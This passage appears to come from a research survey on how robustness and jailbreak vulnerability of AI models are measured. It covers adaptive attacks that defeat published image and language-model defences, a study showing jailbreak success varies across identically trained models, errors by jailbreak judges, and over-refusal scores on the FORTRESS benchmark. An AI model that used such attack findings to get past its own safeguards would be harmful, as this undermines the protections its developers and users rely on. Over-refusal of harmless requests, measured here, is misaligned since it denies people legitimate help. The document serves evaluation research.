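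"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks lowered accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent for six of these and to 55 percent for the seventh. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, which helps explain why adversarial training dominates later work on images.

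Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.

Two comparisons of released image models, by Çağatan and colleagues and by John and Behmanush, also showed signs from this list. Those models had no defence, so badly run attacks are a more likely explanation than masking.

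A model without any of these signs may still have masked gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed with a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Testing by a defence's own developers is not enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive attacks, though no single strategy worked against all 13.

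AutoAttack reduces the problem by combining four different attacks. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of these attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well. Combining attacks also helps when each works only partly. If two attacks each fool the classifier on half of the images, robust accuracy is 50 percent under either one but could be zero under both together. The TGA-ZSR method lost nearly all of its robust accuracy when AutoAttack replaced PGD. AutoAttack is still a fixed set of attacks, so a good score against it does not replace testing with an attack designed for the particular model.

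Measured robustness also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) tests a defence for image-text models. When the attacker restarted PGD eight times instead of once, robust accuracy fell from 85.2 to 54.9 percent on pictures of pets and from 57.6 to 37.8 percent on textures. Many of the differences between fine-tuning methods for CLIP are under five points, so they mean little unless every method faced an equally thorough attack.

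*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. It says adversarial training still works in tests but scales poorly with model size and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. The AdvXL results, on models with up to a billion parameters, are some evidence against the claim that it scales poorly.

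*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, including circuit breakers and Meta-SecAlign, against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Most experiments on language-model training used much weaker tests, so the differences they found might disappear under adaptive attacks.

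### Pretraining twice on the same data

Even with a strong attack, comparing two training choices can mislead if only one model was trained with each. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measured how much models vary when their pretraining data stays the same. The study used DataDecide, a collection of pretrained models from the Allen Institute for AI that covers 25 data recipes, each a text collection with its own filtering and mixing. For each recipe, it includes three models with one billion parameters each, pretrained on 100 billion tokens with different seeds. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

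The team post-trained all 75 models the same way, using supervised fine-tuning with safety data and then DPO. They did this twice per model, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 finished models. Each finished model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's vulnerability on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that are not refusals.

To see whether two models are vulnerable to the same prompts, the team correlated the models' vulnerability rates across all the prompts. Twenty answers per prompt give only a rough estimate of each rate. If a model's true rate on a prompt is 50 percent, the measured rate typically misses it by about 11 points. The measured rates of even two identical models would therefore not correlate perfectly.

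To correct for this noise, the team split each model's answers to every prompt into two halves and correlated the halves with each other. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full set of 20 answers is

$$\rho=\frac{2h}{1+h}$$

and the corrected correlation between models a and b is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

For pairs of models from the same pretraining run on the main data recipe, the raw correlation averaged 0.930. Correcting for each model's reliability of about 0.945 raises this to 0.984. The correction also passed a check in which the team post-trained 12 models again with the same seeds, changing only how the processors shared the work. The old and new versions had a raw correlation of 0.945 and a corrected one of 0.9999.

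| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. Before the experiment, the team predicted that data would matter at least as much as the seed.

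To test whether the seed itself was responsible, they then pretrained one model twice more with its original seed, which kept the starting weights and data order identical. The weights still differed from the first step because GPU computations are not exactly repeatable. Models from these same-seed reruns correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same data and 0.985 for models from the same run. Fixing the seed therefore does not make a pretraining run repeatable in this respect. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no measurable difference.

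Part of the variation lies in how the models represent refusal. On each prompt, the team set a model's position along the direction in its activations that separates harmful from harmless instructions to match the position in a model from another run. Matching this one number per prompt closed about half of the gap between the correlation of models from different runs and that of models from the same run. When the team assigned the numbers to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike.

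A jailbreak test of one model therefore only partly measures the effect of its training data. Some of the prompts put a harmful request into one of 91 ready-made templates. The same template worked best on both models in 67 percent of pairs from the same training run, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different runs on the same data. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in about a quarter of models from another run.

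### How often models break

The choice of data had more influence on a model's average vulnerability, explaining 49 percent of the variance between the 150 models. The pretraining run explained 32 percent and the post-training seed 19 percent. This is consistent with the correlations because a recipe that made a model 10 points more vulnerable on every prompt would raise the model's average by 10 points without changing its correlation with other models.

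The estimate that the data explained 49 percent of the variance is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 70 percent. It also depends on the classifier used to label refusals, which was WildGuard. With Qwen3Guard, the data explained only 23 percent and the pretraining run 49 percent. The experiment shows that data can affect how often a model breaks, but not that it matters more than the pretraining run.

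Someone who compares two training recipes by testing one model from each would often choose the wrong recipe. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 23.4 percent of such comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages. The error rate was 45 percent for recipes less than one point apart and 0.6 percent for recipes at least eight points apart.

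More models per recipe reduce the error, but it matters which stage is repeated. With n_B pretraining runs and n_P post-training seeds for each, the standard error of a recipe's average is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}}$$

Here σ_B, the typical variation between pretraining runs, was 2.7 points, and σ_P, the variation between post-training seeds, was 2.1 points.

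| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 12 | 1 | 1.0 point |

Repeating only the post-training does little to show whether an effect holds up, because every copy inherits the peculiarities of the same pretraining run. Fraser and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning in their seed experiments, so they measured only part of the chance variation.

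The difference between two recipes has a standard error about 1.4 times that of a single recipe. With one model per recipe, that standard error is 4.9 points, so a difference would have to be nearly 10 points to stand out clearly from chance. With three pretraining runs per recipe, a difference of about 5.5 points would be enough. If these figures apply roughly to other tests, the five-point rise that Maini and colleagues saw after filtering could easily be due to chance, but the fall they reported from 38.8 to about 8 percent could not.

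Confidence intervals can hide this problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran every attack with ten seeds, and their intervals for Tülu 3 are only one to three points either way. But the seeds repeat the attack on one released model per training stage, so the intervals describe those models well but don't measure how much the results would vary if Tülu 3 were trained again.

### Limits of the experiment

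The largest models had a billion parameters, far fewer than most assistants in use. The extra difference from a new pretraining run also appeared in smaller models made with the same recipe. It was 0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.211 at 300 million, compared with 0.171 at a billion. These sizes are too close together to predict what happens in much larger models, and testing those would take a lot of compute. One of the team's pretraining runs used about 745 hours of processor time, while an earlier project with 7-billion-parameter models used about 15,000 hours per run on older processors.

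All the main results also come from models trained on the same safety data. When the team replaced it with other public safety data, the vulnerability of models from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558 across the two sets. Most of the drop in correlation came from prompts in WildJailbreak, whose training examples had been part of the original safety data. On the other jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.821. The new safety data also cut average vulnerability from 49 to 25 percent, by WildGuard's labels. A developer's choice of safety data can therefore matter more than the pretraining run, at least for attacks that resemble the safety training examples.

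### Errors by the judge

WildGuard misclassified many responses to the jailbreak prompts. Two of the study's authors labelled 400 responses without knowing which model had written them or how WildGuard had classified them. When their labels were weighted to represent all the responses, 29.7 percent were "not a refusal", compared with 54.9 percent according to WildGuard.

Two numbers describe these errors. Precision is the share of the responses flagged by the judge that people also flag, and recall is the share of the responses flagged by people that the judge finds. The true rate follows from both:

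$$\text{true rate}=\text{judge's rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

WildGuard's precision was 0.528 and its recall 0.977, so its 54.9 percent becomes 0.549 × 0.528 / 0.977, or 29.7 percent. Because recall was nearly perfect, the team corrected their results by precision alone, with a separate value for each of the two prompt sources. This lowered average vulnerability across all 150 models from 0.528 to 0.278. (The average and the precision are both 0.528 by coincidence.)

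Judge errors could also have inflated the correlations, because two models from one run often write nearly the same answer and the judge may make the same mistake on both. To check this, the authors labelled another 1,200 responses from four models. Using their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs, compared with 0.203 using WildGuard's labels. The effect remains, but its size is uncertain, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294. The authors' agreement with each other on refusals was also imperfect, at 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

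A judge may also make more mistakes on some models than on others, which is a harder problem. Suppose two data recipes both have a true rate of 28 percent, but the judge's precision is 0.50 on one and 0.56 on the other. With perfect recall, the reported rates would be 56 and 50 percent, a gap larger than the typical spread between the 25 recipes. The audit found no sign that the judge's precision differed between recipes, but it had only about 16 responses per recipe, far too few to rule this out.

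Checking one automated judge against another is a limited test of its accuracy. In an earlier audit by the same team, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were right 91 to 95 percent of the time when they agreed, but WildGuard was right only about 40 percent of the time when they disagreed. Lu and colleagues' check of their phrase search against WildGuard has the same weakness, though WildGuard is more accurate on plain requests like theirs than on jailbreaks.

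Judges can also miss harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges with human labels on 596 responses. A dedicated safety classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it flagged too many responses as harmful. Three chat models used as judges had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Out of 100 harmful responses, one of these models would find 6 and another 65, so two teams using different judges could report attack success rates that differ about tenfold on identical responses.

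False alarms distort results more when an attack gets repeated attempts, because most tests count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless responses, an attack that makes 20 independent attempts and never produces anything harmful would still appear to succeed 64 percent of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for precision. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

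### Rankings of deployed models

Unlike most controlled experiments, public rankings test the models that people use. One example is *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from the company Scale AI, which has 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts on weapons, political violence and crime. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions for scoring the answer, which leaves less to the judge's discretion. Each also has a harmless version to test for over-refusal. The table gives scores out of 100 for four models from that time. Lower is better in both columns.

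| Model | Risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.1 |

The gap between 14 and 78 is too large to be chance, and it helps someone choosing between these models. But developers can't use it to decide which training choice to copy, because the companies have not published their full training data and recipes, and the models differ in size, pretraining, post-training and probably much else. A low risk score could come from filtered pretraining data, more refusal examples, a different reward in reinforcement learning, or a separate filter around the model.

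The order of the models in one column is also the reverse of their order in the other. Some of the difference in risk may therefore reflect how readily each model refuses anything that sounds dangerous, rather than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The minimum for a trustworthy comparison

To compare two pretraining choices, a researcher needs at least three pretraining runs for each, with the same architecture, number of tokens and post-training. Three runs are enough only if the expected difference is more than about five points. To compare two fine-tuning methods, it makes sense to apply both to the same three or more pretrained models, so that differences between pretraining runs largely cancel out.

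Researchers should test every model with the same attacks and the same compute, increasing the number of steps or attempts until the attack success rate stops rising. Some attacks should differ from those used in training, and at least one should be adapted to each method.

Comparisons of language models also need separate human labels for each training choice, made by people who don't know which model wrote a response. With a judge like WildGuard, labelling 100 randomly chosen flagged responses per choice would leave an error of about 2.6 percentage points in the corrected rate, and labelling 400 would leave about 1.3. Unflagged responses need labels too, because a judge with low recall misses harmful answers.

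Results should include every run's score, not only the average or the best, along with that run's clean accuracy or over-refusal rate.
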